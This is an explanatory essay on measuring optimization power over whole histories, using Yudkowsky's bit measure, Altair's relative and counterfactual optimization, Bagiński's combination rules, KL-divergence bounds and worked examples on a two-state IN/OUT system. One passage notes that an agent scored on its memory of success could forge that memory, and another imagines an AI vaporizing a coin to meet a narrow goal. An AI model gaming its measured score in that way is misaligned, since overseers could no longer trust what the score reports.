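# Measuring optimization over time: how to score whole histories instead of final states

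## Scoring an outcome by how improbable it is

Optimization, in the broad sense common in the theory of agency, is a process that brings a system into a small set of states it would probably not have reached otherwise. Examples include a chess program that keeps reaching won positions and a thermostat that holds a room near 20 degrees through a cold night. Writers have looked for a single scale on which to compare such processes, however they work. Most start with a scale measured in bits, the unit of surprise in information theory.

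Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and reasoning, proposed that scale in 2008 in posts now on the forum LessWrong. His measure scores one outcome, the state in which a system ends up, but many goals also concern time. A thermostat fails if it brings the room to 20 degrees for only one minute at dawn, and a courier fails if he arrives a week late, though both may finish in exactly the right state.

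### The measure and its parts

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment, and a *history*, or trajectory, is the sequence of states that the system passes through. In chess, a state is a position on the board and a history is a game. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take after each observed history. The *baseline* is the probability distribution over states or histories when the optimizer is absent or inactive.

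In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from an ordering of the states from worse to better and a measure on the space of states, which for a finite space can be a simple count. Take the state that the system reached. Collect every state that ranks as high or higher, find what share of the whole space these states fill, and take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share. With a baseline in place of the count, the formula is

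optimization power of x = −log₂ (baseline probability of a state at least as good as x).

A baseline probability of one in eight gives 3 bits. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is an optimizer with 20 bits, which can hit a target of about one in a million. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly moves from counting outcomes to using their probabilities, with a baseline that describes what one expects to happen if one does nothing or takes some default action. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes then scores 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well is one in four.

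The measure pools all the states that are at least as good as the outcome, because the improbability of one exact state is no sign that anyone aimed at it. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips, for example, has a probability of about one in a billion. Ranking the sequences from worst to best removes this problem, since most of them fall somewhere in the middle and share their place with many others. The measure takes a logarithm because the raw probabilities are tiny. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the number of random shuffles of a book's letters it would take to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

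Yudkowsky interprets the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present, and he concludes that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a common mistake in interpreting p-values. If any optimizer in the situation would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though its baseline probability is only 1/1024. The objection is sound, because the score measures only where an outcome falls in the ordering, and the odds that an optimizer produced it also depend on what that optimizer would have achieved.

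### Absolute and relative optimization

Alex Altair (2023), in *Introduction to optimization*, a draft that he published unfinished, restated the idea for any system whose state changes over time. He avoids the phrase "preference ordering", because no mind need hold the preference. Space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater move up the ordering "lower is better" without wanting anything. For a state x, Altair adds up the baseline probabilities of x and of every state that ranks level with it or above it, and writes the sum as pₓ. The *absolute optimization* of x is

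Ω_abs(x) = log₂(1/pₓ),

which is Yudkowsky's score under another name. *Relative optimization* is the difference between two states, for a system that goes from x to y:

Ω(y|x) = Ω_abs(y) − Ω_abs(x) = log₂(pₓ/p_y).

His example is three fair coins, with more heads ranking higher. All eight outcomes are at least as good as three tails, so three tails scores 0 bits. Seven of the eight have at least one head, so exactly one head scores log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Two heads scores 1 bit, since half of the outcomes do at least that well, and three heads scores 3 bits. If someone finds the coins showing one head and turns the other two over, the relative optimization is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Turning those two back over scores −2.81 bits, and leaving the coins alone scores 0.

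Altair questions where the absolute scale puts its zero. A state in the middle of the ordering scores one bit, even though an untouched system lands above the middle half the time. Three untouched coins average 0.82 bits. He expects relative optimization to be more useful, and compares absolute optimization to voltage, which has meaning only between two points.

A policy usually leads to a spread of outcomes, so scoring it takes one further step. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* averages the score over that spread. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows why some such step is unavoidable. In its example, one agent reaches the best state or the third-best with equal probability, and another reaches the second-best with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. The ordering alone cannot rank these agents. If there are eight equally likely states, the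 first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. But comparing these averages treats bits as amounts of value, and nothing in the ordering supports that. A different baseline would assign different bits to the same four states and could reverse the ranking.

### A system that is IN or OUT

A smaller system with two states, IN and OUT, shows the role of time more clearly. The *target region*, the set of states that count as success, contains only IN. The system starts in OUT at step 0. Without intervention, it moves from OUT to IN with probability 0.01 at each step, and from IN to OUT with probability 0.09. On average, it takes 100 steps to first reach IN and then stays there for about 11.

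Let q be the baseline probability that the system is IN at some step. One step later the probability is 0.91q + 0.01(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.9q + 0.01. If q is 0.1, it stays at 0.1. From any other value, the gap to 0.1 shrinks by a tenth at each step. Since q starts at 0, the baseline probability of being IN at exactly step T is

P(IN at step T) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^T).

At T = 1, the probability of being IN is 0.01, so a system that is IN at that step scores 6.64 bits. At T = 10, the probability is 0.065 and the score is 3.94 bits. At T = 100, the probability is almost exactly 0.1 and the score is 3.32 bits. A system that is OUT scores 0 at every step, because both states are at least as good as OUT.

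The score for IN depends on the baseline and the ordering. If the two states are treated as equally likely, as in the counting version of the measure, IN scores 1 bit at every step. If the original baseline is kept but the ordering is reversed, so that OUT is the success, a system that is OUT at step 10 scores 0.10 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, an early post on the subject, already raises the question of what "a million random tries" means. Altair describes the same difficulty with a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. The baseline could be spread evenly over all of the space between the planets, only over the places that the fuel's energy allows, or only over orbits through the launch point. The more one assumes, the less surprising a safe landing becomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that, for someone who knows everything, nothing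 would ever be an optimizer. Altair's answer is that the measure always supposes that no optimizer is present, so knowledge about the optimizer should not enter the baseline. That answer works where one can say what the system would be like without the optimizer. The two transition probabilities specify this for the IN/OUT system, but people can reasonably disagree about a company or an animal, and their scores will differ. The ordering is also open to choice, and anyone who picks it after seeing the outcome can make the score as high as the baseline allows.

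### What a score at one step leaves out

Four histories of the IN/OUT system, scored at step 10 and again at step 100, come out as follows.

| History | Steps spent IN, up to step 100 | Score at step 10 | Score at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 1 and stays | 100 | 3.94 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Enters for the first time at step 100 | 1 | 0 | 3.32 bits |
| Enters at step 1 and leaves at step 100 | 99 | 3.94 bits | 0 |
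| Enters at step 10 and leaves at step 11 for good | 1 | 3.94 bits | 0 |

The score at step 100 is the same for a system that reached the target at once and one that reached it at the last moment. If the target is a patient's recovery or a working bridge, the difference between these histories is most of what people care about. Scoring both steps does not help. The third and fourth histories have the same pair of scores, though one system spent 99 steps IN and the other spent only one.

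Another reason the score ignores length of stay is that it has a ceiling, which depends only on the baseline probability of the best states. A reader of the 2008 post gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then searches the universe to make sure the coin is gone. Similarly, a controller that enters IN at step 1 and keeps itself there against every disturbance can score at most 3.32 bits at step 100, and a system that wanders in by luck at step 100 scores the same.

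Altair accepts that a state gets no credit for leading to a better one later. He calls how optimized a state is "a timeless, static feature of each state". Rocket samples that sit ready for launch rank no higher than samples that have just burned up in an explosion, because neither set is safely on Earth. This keeps the ordering simple, and he notes that one could compute the expected value of where a state will lead, but only after ranking the states themselves.

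In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, including time. A commenter there noted that if neither time nor the number of attempts counts, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Dividing by time penalizes a slow search, but it does not distinguish a result that lasted from one that vanished a step later.

The score also depends on the end time T. Some processes, such as chess games and auctions, have a natural last step, but a thermostat does not, and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats its end time as a free parameter. One could wait until the system settles, but that requires choosing a test for when it has settled. In the IN/OUT system, a controller that enters IN at step 1 and stays there scores 6.64 bits at the start and 3.32 at step 100. Its state has not changed, but the baseline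 is more likely to be IN by then.

This also causes a problem for relative optimization. By the formula, the move from IN at step 1 to IN at step 100 scores −3.32 bits, as if the controller had undone half of its work. Altair allows the baseline to change from step to step, but he warns in a note that some properties of relative optimization, such as a score of 0 for no change, assume the same distribution for both states. A fixed baseline, such as the long-run probability of 0.1 at every step, restores these properties. Staying IN then scores 0, and entering scores 3.32 bits whenever it happens. However, the baseline no longer reflects that the system started OUT, so an entry at step 1, which is unlikely to happen by chance, scores no more than an entry at step 100.

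A note to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues for scoring only the final state. It claims that the goodness of later states screens off the goodness of earlier ones, so one never needs to add up scores along a history. If an agent cares that something once happened, its memory of the event is part of the final state, and the ordering can take account of it there. This argument holds for systems that keep records. The IN/OUT system keeps none, so its state at step 100 is the same whether it has been IN for 99 steps or has only just arrived. Adding a counter of the steps spent IN to the state would let the score at step 100 distinguish the first two rows of the table. But to capture every difference that might matter, the state would have to record the whole past, and an ordering of such states is already an ordering of histories.

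## Scoring each moment of a history and combining the scores

The simplest way to order histories is to build on the ordering of states. Every step of a history has a place in that ordering, and with a baseline it also has a score in bits, so one can score each step separately and combine the results into a single value. Mateusz Bagiński went through the possible ways of combining them in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, which grew out of a research project that Altair led in 2024. He imagines several agents that each act on the same environment and produce a history, and asks which agent optimized best.

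### Ways of combining the scores

Bagiński first considers an ordering of states without probabilities. An ordering lets one compare two states but not add or average them. One could number the states upward from the worst and average the numbers, but he calls this an "unjustified hack", much like assuming equal odds when one has no idea of the odds. Without numbers, the only option is to judge the whole history by one of its steps.

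The simplest choice is to score only the final step, which requires either an end time, called the horizon, or a test for when the history has settled. Such a test can mislead. Suppose the IN/OUT system counts as settled after ten successive steps in the same state. An untouched system stays OUT for its first ten steps with probability 0.90, so it will usually pass the test while OUT, although it is certain to enter IN eventually. A system that enters IN at step 1 and leaves at step 100 also passes early, and counts as a full success.

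A quantile instead ranks the steps in a window from worst to best and picks the step at a certain position. The maximum picks the best step, so a single visit to the target is enough. The minimum picks the worst step, so it rewards stability, and one step outside the target fails the whole window. Bagiński finds the minimum unsatisfying because the best agent is then the one that lets the state degrade least. In a note he suggests varying the quantile to move between favoring the largest gains and favoring the smallest losses. Both the quantile and the window are free choices, and the window alone can determine the result. If it opens at step 0, every history of the IN/OUT system fails under the minimum, since they all start OUT.

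Adding up scores requires numerical scores, which Bagiński takes from Altair's absolute optimization. A plain sum up to a horizon rewards total time in the target, but the horizon has to be chosen. A discounted sum rewards early arrival because each step's weight is the previous step's weight times a constant below 1, which also has to be chosen. The table applies these rules to four histories over steps 1 to 100, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

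| History | Best step | Median step | Worst step | Sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 1 and stays | IN | IN | IN | 351.8 bits | 40.7 bits |
| Enters for the first time at step 100 | IN | OUT | OUT | 3.3 bits | 0.0 bits |
| Enters at step 1 and leaves at step 100 | IN | IN | OUT | 348.4 bits | 40.7 bits |
| Enters at step 10 and leaves at step 11 for good | IN | OUT | OUT | 3.9 bits | 1.4 bits |

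The system that enters at step 1 and stays is at least as good at every step as the other three, so any sensible rule ranks it first or tied for first. But a system that is IN for steps 1 to 99 and one that is IN only at step 100 each do better at some steps, so the ordering of states isn't enough to determine which history is better. Bagiński credits Altair with the open question of when an ordering of states yields a nearly complete ordering of histories.

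Another intuitive standard is that the state never gets worse from one step to the next. The two systems that enter IN and never leave would pass. Bagiński objects that this excludes agents that let the state slip for a while and more than make up for it later. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair sketches such a case with a curve of bits over time that sinks, then recovers and overtakes a curve that had been rising all along. He compares it to investing, and thinks such a dip could indicate the presence of an agent. Reading the whole curve avoids choosing a rule, but gives no single number for ranking two systems. Bagiński also considers cutting the history into episodes and scoring each one. That requires deciding where to cut and how to combine the steps within an episode, and the second decision is the original problem on a smaller scale.

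He ends up sceptical of the whole ordinal approach. Summing the bits turns optimization into reward maximization, the problem studied in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number at each step and seeks the largest total. If measuring optimization always leads there, he sees less use in a definition whose advantage is that it needs only an ordering. His worry is justified for sums, which treat bits as amounts of value, just as averages do.

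### A baseline that changes with time

Bagiński derives the baseline from a reference agent, which may do nothing. Running this agent from a known start gives a separate probability distribution over states for each step. In his draft *Introduction to optimization*, Altair lets the baseline vary because the distribution describes what an observer expects, which can change between an earlier state and a later one.

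This is why the score of a system that stays IN falls, mostly in the early steps. IN scores 6.64 bits at step 1, 5.72 at step 2, 3.94 at step 10 and 3.38 at step 30, and the score approaches 3.32. When the scores are summed, the moving baseline gives a step spent IN at the start twice the weight of one at step 100, an implicit discount unrelated to anyone's goals.

Research on side effects, which tries to keep artificial agents from making needless changes to their surroundings, has to make a similar choice. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), its methods typically define a baseline state or trajectory, often the trajectory that follows if the agent takes no action, and penalize departures from it. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that leaves the IN/OUT system alone is penalized whenever the system moves IN by itself. If the baseline is the no-action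 trajectory, the agent need not be penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. The paper also describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, in which the agent can hand any decision to a human and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For a thermostat, the baseline would then be a person at the dial instead of an unheated room, and keeping the room at a steady 20 degrees would count for much less.

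### Counterfactual optimization

Altair has another way of allowing for drift. In the toolbox draft he proposes *counterfactual optimization* for systems that tend to move up or down the ordering by default. Let fᵗ(x) be the state that x turns into after t steps. The relative optimization over that span is Ω(fᵗ(x)|x). Now take a set X of starting states, either all the possible ones or a sample, and average this quantity over the set:

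Ω_avg(X, t) = (1/|X|) × Σ Ω(fᵗ(x)|x), summed over every x in X.

Counterfactual optimization is the difference between the two:

Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(fᵗ(x)|x) − Ω_avg(X, t).

Altair's formulas assume that each state has exactly one successor. The IN/OUT system moves at random, so an average over untouched runs from the same start can replace his average over starting states. With the fixed baseline of 0.1, IN scores 3.32 bits and OUT scores 0. Over ten steps from OUT, an untouched system gains 0.22 bits on average, because it has a probability of 0.065 of being IN at step 10. A controller that has brought the system IN by then gains 3.32 bits, and its counterfactual optimization is 3.11 bits.

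The correction matters more when the system starts IN. Ten steps later, an untouched system is IN with probability 0.41 and has lost an average of 1.95 bits. A controller that keeps the system IN has a relative optimization of 0, since nothing has changed, but its counterfactual optimization is 1.95 bits over 10 steps and 2.99 bits over 100. Counterfactual optimization therefore counts preventing a decline as optimization. Altair's example is a bottlecap. The water stays where it was, so the cap looks like an optimizer only by comparison with what water does in bottles without one.

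A commenter on the draft thought that a bottlecap is not an optimizer because it lacks robustness, since it stops keeping the water in once its surroundings change. Altair treats robustness separately, as how much one can alter the starting state before the optimization disappears. He outlines a test in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The test would start with a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting small moving shapes called gliders. One would flip each cell of the board in turn, run the game for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. He expected most flips to eliminate either no gliders or nearly all of them, but he had not run the calculation.

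Counterfactual optimization has its own free parameter, the set X. If X contains only starting states in which the controller is present and working, the average already includes the controller's effect, and the score comes out near 0. Altair also left himself a reminder to show that the correction is equivalent to updating the baseline distribution. In the IN/OUT example, the baseline for step 10 makes IN worth 3.94 bits, while the correction makes entering it worth 3.11, so any equivalence would have to be looser than equal scores.

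The correction does not affect the choice between agents. Bagiński points out that the starting score and the average do not depend on which agent is under test, so the agent with the highest expected counterfactual optimization is the one with the highest expected score at step t. The measure also ignores everything that happens between the beginning and end of the span.

### Why adding the scores misleads

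Only the sums take account of every step in the window and of how many there are, but they overstate how improbable sustained success is because they count the same luck many times. If a system is IN at every step from 10 to 110, its 101 scores add up to about 341 bits, which would correspond to odds of roughly one in 10¹⁰³. The actual baseline probability of being IN throughout is about one in 190,000, or 17.5 bits, because the system has to be IN at step 10 and then stay IN for a hundred steps, with a 0.91 chance of staying at each.

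Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which gives the joint probability only if the steps are independent. Here they are strongly correlated. Once the system is IN at one step, it has a probability of 0.91 of being IN at the next, so that next step should add 0.14 bits. The sum instead adds 3.32 bits or more again, as if the system had to enter anew at each step.

The size of the error also depends on how often one records the system. Suppose the same system is recorded at half-steps, with the transition probabilities adjusted so that two half-steps have the same effect as one full step. The sum over the same stretch of time rises to about 679 bits. The joint event scores about 17.6 bits, only slightly more than before, because the finer record also excludes brief exits between full steps.

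Even an untouched system scores well by this standard, collecting about 33 bits on average between steps 10 and 110. A single chance visit lasts about 11 steps and is worth about 37 bits. An untouched system makes such a visit about once every 111 steps, so the 37 bits are not a measure of surprise, which would imply odds of more than 100 billion to one against the visit.

Logarithms of probabilities can be summed over a history when each probability is conditional on what came before, because conditional probabilities multiply. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses such a sum to score how well a model that assumes a given goal predicts an agent's decisions. For each decision, the measure takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice, conditional on the variables that the decision depends on, and subtracts the logarithm of the choice's probability under uniformly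 random choice. If an agent chooses once between two directions and heads for a piece of cheese with probability 0.8, the best such model scores 0.28 bits. The measure applies only to choices, so it cannot score a history of states with no known decision-maker.

### Whether earlier states matter

The argument that later states screen off earlier ones comes from Altair. If it is right, there is no point in combining the scores. The term "screen off" comes from probability theory, where fact B screens off fact A if someone who already knows B learns nothing more from A.

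He is right about predicting the future. The chance that the IN/OUT system will be IN at the next step depends only on where it is now, and a complete description of a state ought to have this property. But the present state can contain everything relevant to what will happen without containing everything relevant to how well things have gone. A reservoir may have to stay below its flood mark all year, and the water level on 31 December can be the same whether or not it overflowed in April. Two patients may be equally healthy at the end of treatment even though one spent six months in pain and the other felt none.

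Altair would reply that a flood leaves ruined houses and a memory in everyone who lived through it, so the full state in December differs. This works well for floods but less well for a pain that the patient has forgotten, because it depends on the past always leaving a trace. In Altair's framework, a state has only one possible future but can have several possible pasts. For example, probes that land on opposite sides of a crater come to rest in the same place at the bottom. In the Game of Life, a single live cell on an empty board dies at once, and the board is then identical to one that was always empty. An ordering of final states cannot distinguish between pasts that lead to the same state. If a system's laws never let different pasts lead to the same state, the final state determines the whole path, but an ordering that took the path into account would have to rank states by faint traces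 of it.

Altair concedes that his intuition rests partly on counting the agent's memory as part of the state. Bagiński splits the world into an agent and an environment and ranks only the environment, because if the ordering covered the agent's internal state, an agent could move up it by changing itself and leaving the environment as it was. Altair's appeal to memory faces the same problem, since an agent scored on remembering a success can do equally well by forging the memory. The record therefore has to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

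### Writing the past into the state

A modeller can supply such a record by redefining the state from IN or OUT to a step number, a position, and whatever facts about the past the goal requires. The size of the record therefore depends on the goal.

| Goal, judged at step 100 | What the state must include besides the position | Possible states at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Be IN at step 100 | A clock | 2 |
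| Have been IN at least once | A clock and a permanent mark for the first visit | 3 |
| Have spent as many steps IN as possible | A clock and a counter of steps spent IN | 200 |
| Any goal about the path | The full list of past positions | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

With the record in place, the ordinary score for a final state gives sensible answers. An untouched system has a 0.63 probability of visiting IN at least once by step 100, so a state with the mark scores 0.66 bits. The maximum of the per-step scores gave 3.94 bits to the system that dropped in at step 10, which is too high because it doesn't account for the hundred chances an untouched system has to do the same. The minimum can be too low. For a system that is IN from step 10 to step 110, the lowest per-step score is 3.32 bits, but a mark that survives only if the system never left scores 17.5 bits.

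A system whose state includes the time never returns to an earlier state, so it has no long-run distribution, and the fixed baseline of 0.1 must be replaced by one that changes with every step. Splitting the states also causes trouble for goals that name one exact state. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which measures in bits how able people are to reach their goals, considers identifying each goal with a single final state and rejects the idea as too specific, partly because such goals behave badly when someone refines the model of the world. Adding a clock and a record is such a refinement, since the one state IN becomes a hundred states once it carries a counter. A goal that names a region avoids this problem, because the region can include all the new versions of IN.

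This supports Altair's position, since the score again depends only on the final state. But the ordering must now rank different pasts. With a counter, someone has to decide whether sixty early steps IN are as good as sixty late ones. With the full list, there are about 10³⁰ records to rank, one for every possible history, which is too many to consider individually. In practice, one has to group the histories by a simpler property, such as a count or the result of a yes-or-no test.

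## Scoring a whole history as one event

Let E be the set of a system's possible histories that pass a yes-or-no test. One can then ask how likely the baseline was to produce a history in E, without needing a rule for combining separate steps. Answering this requires a probability distribution over whole histories, called a *path law*. The baseline has a path law, written P₀, and so does every policy.

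In the IN/OUT system, the probability of a history is the product of its transition probabilities. Entering IN at step 1 and staying until step 10 has a probability of 0.01 × 0.91⁹, or about 0.0043. Staying OUT for nine steps and entering at step 10 has a probability of 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0091. If E is "IN at step 10", it contains 512 histories, one for each way of spending the first nine steps, and their probabilities add up to 0.065, as before. The score is

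score of E = −log₂ P₀(E),

which is again 3.94 bits. This is Yudkowsky's formula with histories in place of states. If a goal has degrees, such as spending as many steps as possible IN, each history gets its own set E, made up of every history that did at least as well.

A goal about the final state is the special case where only the last step decides whether a history belongs to E. E can also be the set of histories that reach a region by a deadline, or the set that never leave it. Every history in E gets the same score, so the definition of E has to account for any difference that matters. The two histories above both score 3.94 bits for "IN at step 10", but only the first belongs to the smaller set "IN at every step from 1 to 10", for which it scores 7.87 bits.

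### How the score divides over the steps

If E consists of a demand at each step, E₁ to E_T, the chain rule of probability, by which conditional probabilities multiply, splits the score into a sum of conditional scores:

−log₂ P₀(E) = Σ −log₂ P₀(Eₜ | E₁, …, Eₜ₋₁).

The 7.87 bits for "IN at every step from 1 to 10" consist of 6.64 bits for entering IN at step 1 and about 0.14 bits for each of the nine later steps. The unconditional scores of the same ten steps add up to 47.8 bits.

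Many goals can't be split into requirements on individual steps, but the score can still be spread over time. Let V be the baseline probability that the full history will be in E, given everything that has happened so far. V starts at P₀(E) and reaches 1 when success is certain. Each step's credit is log₂(V after the step / V before the step). The intermediate values cancel when the credits are added, so the credits for any successful history sum to −log₂ P₀(E).

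With "IN at step 10" as the goal, a system that enters at step 1 raises V from 0.065 to 0.449 and gains 2.78 bits. It gains the remaining 1.16 by staying IN for the other nine steps. A system that waits until the last step loses 2.70 bits as V falls to 0.01, then gains 6.64 bits by entering. Both systems total 3.94 bits. A history that fails ends with V at zero, so its total is minus infinity. Recording the system at half-steps splits the total into more parts but doesn't change it, as long as E still means the same thing.

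### A policy that succeeds some of the time

These scores apply to a history that has already succeeded. A policy usually succeeds only with some probability p, while the baseline succeeds with probability δ = P₀(E). Suppose the goal is to be IN at step 100, which the baseline achieves with probability 0.1, and a controller achieves it with probability 0.9. There are three natural ways of giving the controller credit. The log ratio is log₂(p/δ). The *lift* is (p − δ)/δ, the fractional increase in the probability of success. The binary KL divergence is

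d(p‖δ) = p log₂(p/δ) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − δ)).

The KL divergence measures, in bits, how far one distribution is from another. The binary version compares only the chances of success and failure.

| Probability of success p, when δ = 0.1 | Log ratio | Lift | Binary KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −1 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 bits | 1 | 0.06 bits |
| 0.5 | 2.32 bits | 4 | 0.74 bits |
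| 0.9 | 3.17 bits | 8 | 2.54 bits |
| 1 | 3.32 bits | 9 | 3.32 bits |

All three measures rank these policies in the same order when p is above δ. Below δ, the KL divergence needs a minus sign, because it is positive on either side of δ. The measures disagree more when the goals differ. Suppose a policy reaches a one-in-a-million goal once in a thousand attempts. Its log ratio is 9.97 bits and its lift is 999, far more than the 3.32 bits and lift of 9 for a controller that always gets IN at step 100. Its KL divergence is only 0.0085 bits, because the policy still fails nearly every time, as the baseline does.

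The original score per run approaches the KL divergence d(p‖δ) as the number of independent runs grows. For example, if the 0.9 controller succeeds in 90 of 100 independent runs, the baseline probability of at least 90 successes corresponds to 256.5 bits, close to 100 times the KL divergence of 2.54 bits. The log ratio suits tasks made of independent stages that must all succeed, because the stages' probabilities multiply and their log ratios add. The lift is proportional to the gain in p, so one can average it over random choices between policies, but across several goals the rarest one can easily dominate the average.

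A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested a fourth credit, the average score of a policy's outcomes against the baseline minus their average score against the policy's own distribution. For a yes-or-no goal this equals p log₂(p/δ), or 2.85 bits for the 0.9 controller. However, a policy that never succeeds scores 0, the same as the baseline, while one that succeeds half as often as the baseline scores −0.05.

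### The smallest change that guarantees success

The KL divergence also connects the score of E to the amount by which a policy changes the path law. For a policy with path law Q, the full divergence is

D(Q‖P₀) = Σ Q(h) log₂(Q(h)/P₀(h)), summed over every history h.

Suppose that Q makes E certain. Many path laws do this, and one can ask which of them lies nearest the baseline. The answer is the baseline conditioned on E, the law that one gets by deleting every history outside E and scaling up the rest. Call it P_E. For a history in E, P_E(h) = P₀(h)/P₀(E), so

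log₂(Q(h)/P₀(h)) = log₂(Q(h)/P_E(h)) − log₂ P₀(E).

Averaging both sides over the histories that Q produces gives

D(Q‖P₀) = D(Q‖P_E) − log₂ P₀(E).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. D(Q‖P₀) is therefore at least −log₂ P₀(E), with equality only when Q = P_E. So the score of E is also the smallest change to the path law that guarantees E. By a similar argument, the smallest change that produces E with probability p is d(p‖δ). The law that attains it draws from P_E with probability p, and otherwise from the baseline conditioned on E not occurring.

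For "IN at step 10", the conditioned law starts close to the baseline, raising the chance of entering at the first step from 0.01 to only 0.069. The chance of entering at the next step is 0.48 if the system is still OUT after eight steps, and 1 if it is still OUT after nine. A controller that forces entry at step 1 and holds the system there has a divergence of 7.87 bits. That is 3.93 bits more than this goal requires, but exactly the minimum if the goal is to be IN at all ten steps.

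Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agency, proposed a measure on this principle. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. Any disturbance beyond that adds nothing to the score. The measure depends only on how utility ranks probability distributions, so rescaling the utility doesn't affect it. Garrabrant uses KL divergence as the disturbance but puts the baseline first, D(P₀‖Q), which averages over the histories that the baseline would produce. For a yes-or-no goal, the score becomes d(δ‖p).

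The order of the two distributions makes no difference for the 0.9 controller, because 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1. At p = 0.99, Garrabrant's order gives 5.51 bits and the reverse gives 3.21. At p = 1 his order gives infinity, since the baseline sometimes fails and the policy never does. A system that is certain to succeed would then have infinite optimization power even for a goal as easy as a coin flip. His idea does not depend on this measure of disturbance, and putting the policy first restores the ceiling of −log₂ δ. When a policy does worse than the baseline, Garrabrant's score is negative and equal in size to the least disturbance that would raise the policy to the baseline's level. A policy that never succeeds at the 0.1 goal scores −0.15 bits.

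Measures of this kind lack a convenient property of Yudkowsky's, because no score for individual histories averages out to the score of a policy. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to run a controller that always succeeds or do nothing. Their chance of success is 0.55, which is worth 0.90 bits by d(p‖δ), but the average of the two policies' scores is 1.66 bits. Whether this is a defect depends on whether one wants to measure a policy or add up the merits of its results.

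Control theorists use the same penalty in KL control, which Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen developed in the 2000s. The controller sets the transition probabilities directly. At each step it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its probabilities from the system's passive ones, plus a penalty for being in an undesirable state. By the chain rule, the expected divergences add up to the divergence between the path laws. The best controller multiplies each passive transition probability by a factor that is larger when the next state has better prospects, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the only state penalty is an infinite one for missing E, that factor is V, and the best controller is the conditioned baseline.

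### Lift over rare and valid histories

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses lift as a general measure of intelligence, on a scale from a passive gas to human writers and beyond. The preprint starts from a set of valid histories. Valid means physically possible in physics, and in writing it can mean grammatical, coherent and relevant to the task. A *rare-valid set* contains valid histories whose total probability under the baseline is a small number δ, and a system's score is its lift on that set. Requiring rarity prevents a system from earning much credit for rearranging futures that were already common, and requiring validity prevents random noise from earning credit for being improbable.

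Chattopadhyay proves that if a policy reaches a rare-valid set with probability p, its path law must have a KL divergence of at least d(p‖δ) from the baseline. The proof groups histories by whether they fall inside or outside the set, and uses the fact that merging histories into classes never increases KL divergence. By the conditioning argument, this bound is attainable when the path law is unrestricted.

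The score depends heavily on how the set is chosen. Chattopadhyay suggests filling it with the least likely valid histories until their total probability reaches δ. If the valid histories are those that are IN at step 100, the least likely ones keep flickering between IN and OUT. A controller that enters at step 1 and stays produces a much more likely history, so if δ is small enough, that history falls outside the set and the controller's lift is −1, the worst possible. The preprint defines an overall score as the limit as δ goes to 0, so the problem affects that score too. Grouping similar histories or requiring valid histories to be steady can avoid the problem, but those choices then determine the score.

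Two of the theorems relate lift to *fidelity* (Φ), the share of the rare-valid set, weighted by baseline probability, that a system's internal model recognizes as futures the system could aim for. The first theorem assumes that a policy makes recognized histories at most α times as likely as at baseline and makes unrecognized ones no more likely. The lift is then at most (α − 1)Φ, so if α is 10, a lift of 8 requires a fidelity of at least about 0.89. The second assumes that the policy makes recognized histories at least α times as likely and unrecognized ones at least β times as likely, with β no greater than α. The lift is then at least αΦ + β(1 − Φ) − 1, which approaches α − 1 as fidelity approaches 1.

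Chattopadhyay concludes from these results that intelligence requires a system to simulate itself acting in the world. The theorems are correct, but the conclusion rests mainly on the assumption that unrecognized histories become no more likely. A spring latch that keeps the IN/OUT system from leaving IN has no model of anything, yet it raises the probability of being IN at step 100 from 0.1 to 0.63, a lift of 5.3. The assumption rules out such devices in advance. The theorems also concern the lift that a system computes inside its own model, with a rare-valid set that the model represents, so a system with a false picture of the world could have perfect fidelity. Chattopadhyay treats turning simulated lift into a real change as a separate question.

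The worked examples cover an enormous range.

| System | Lift | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left alone | 0 | The system is its own baseline |
| Controller with one fixed feedback rule | 1 to 99 | An assumed amplification of 2 to 100 times |
| Controller acting in 7 to 10 stages | 127 to 1,023 | An assumed doubling at each stage |
| GPT-5 writing prose | 6.25 × 10¹³ | The human figure divided by 8 |
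| Expert human writing prose | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Estimated numbers of sentences |
| Maxwell's demon | about 10³¹⁴⁶ | The physics of random fluctuations |

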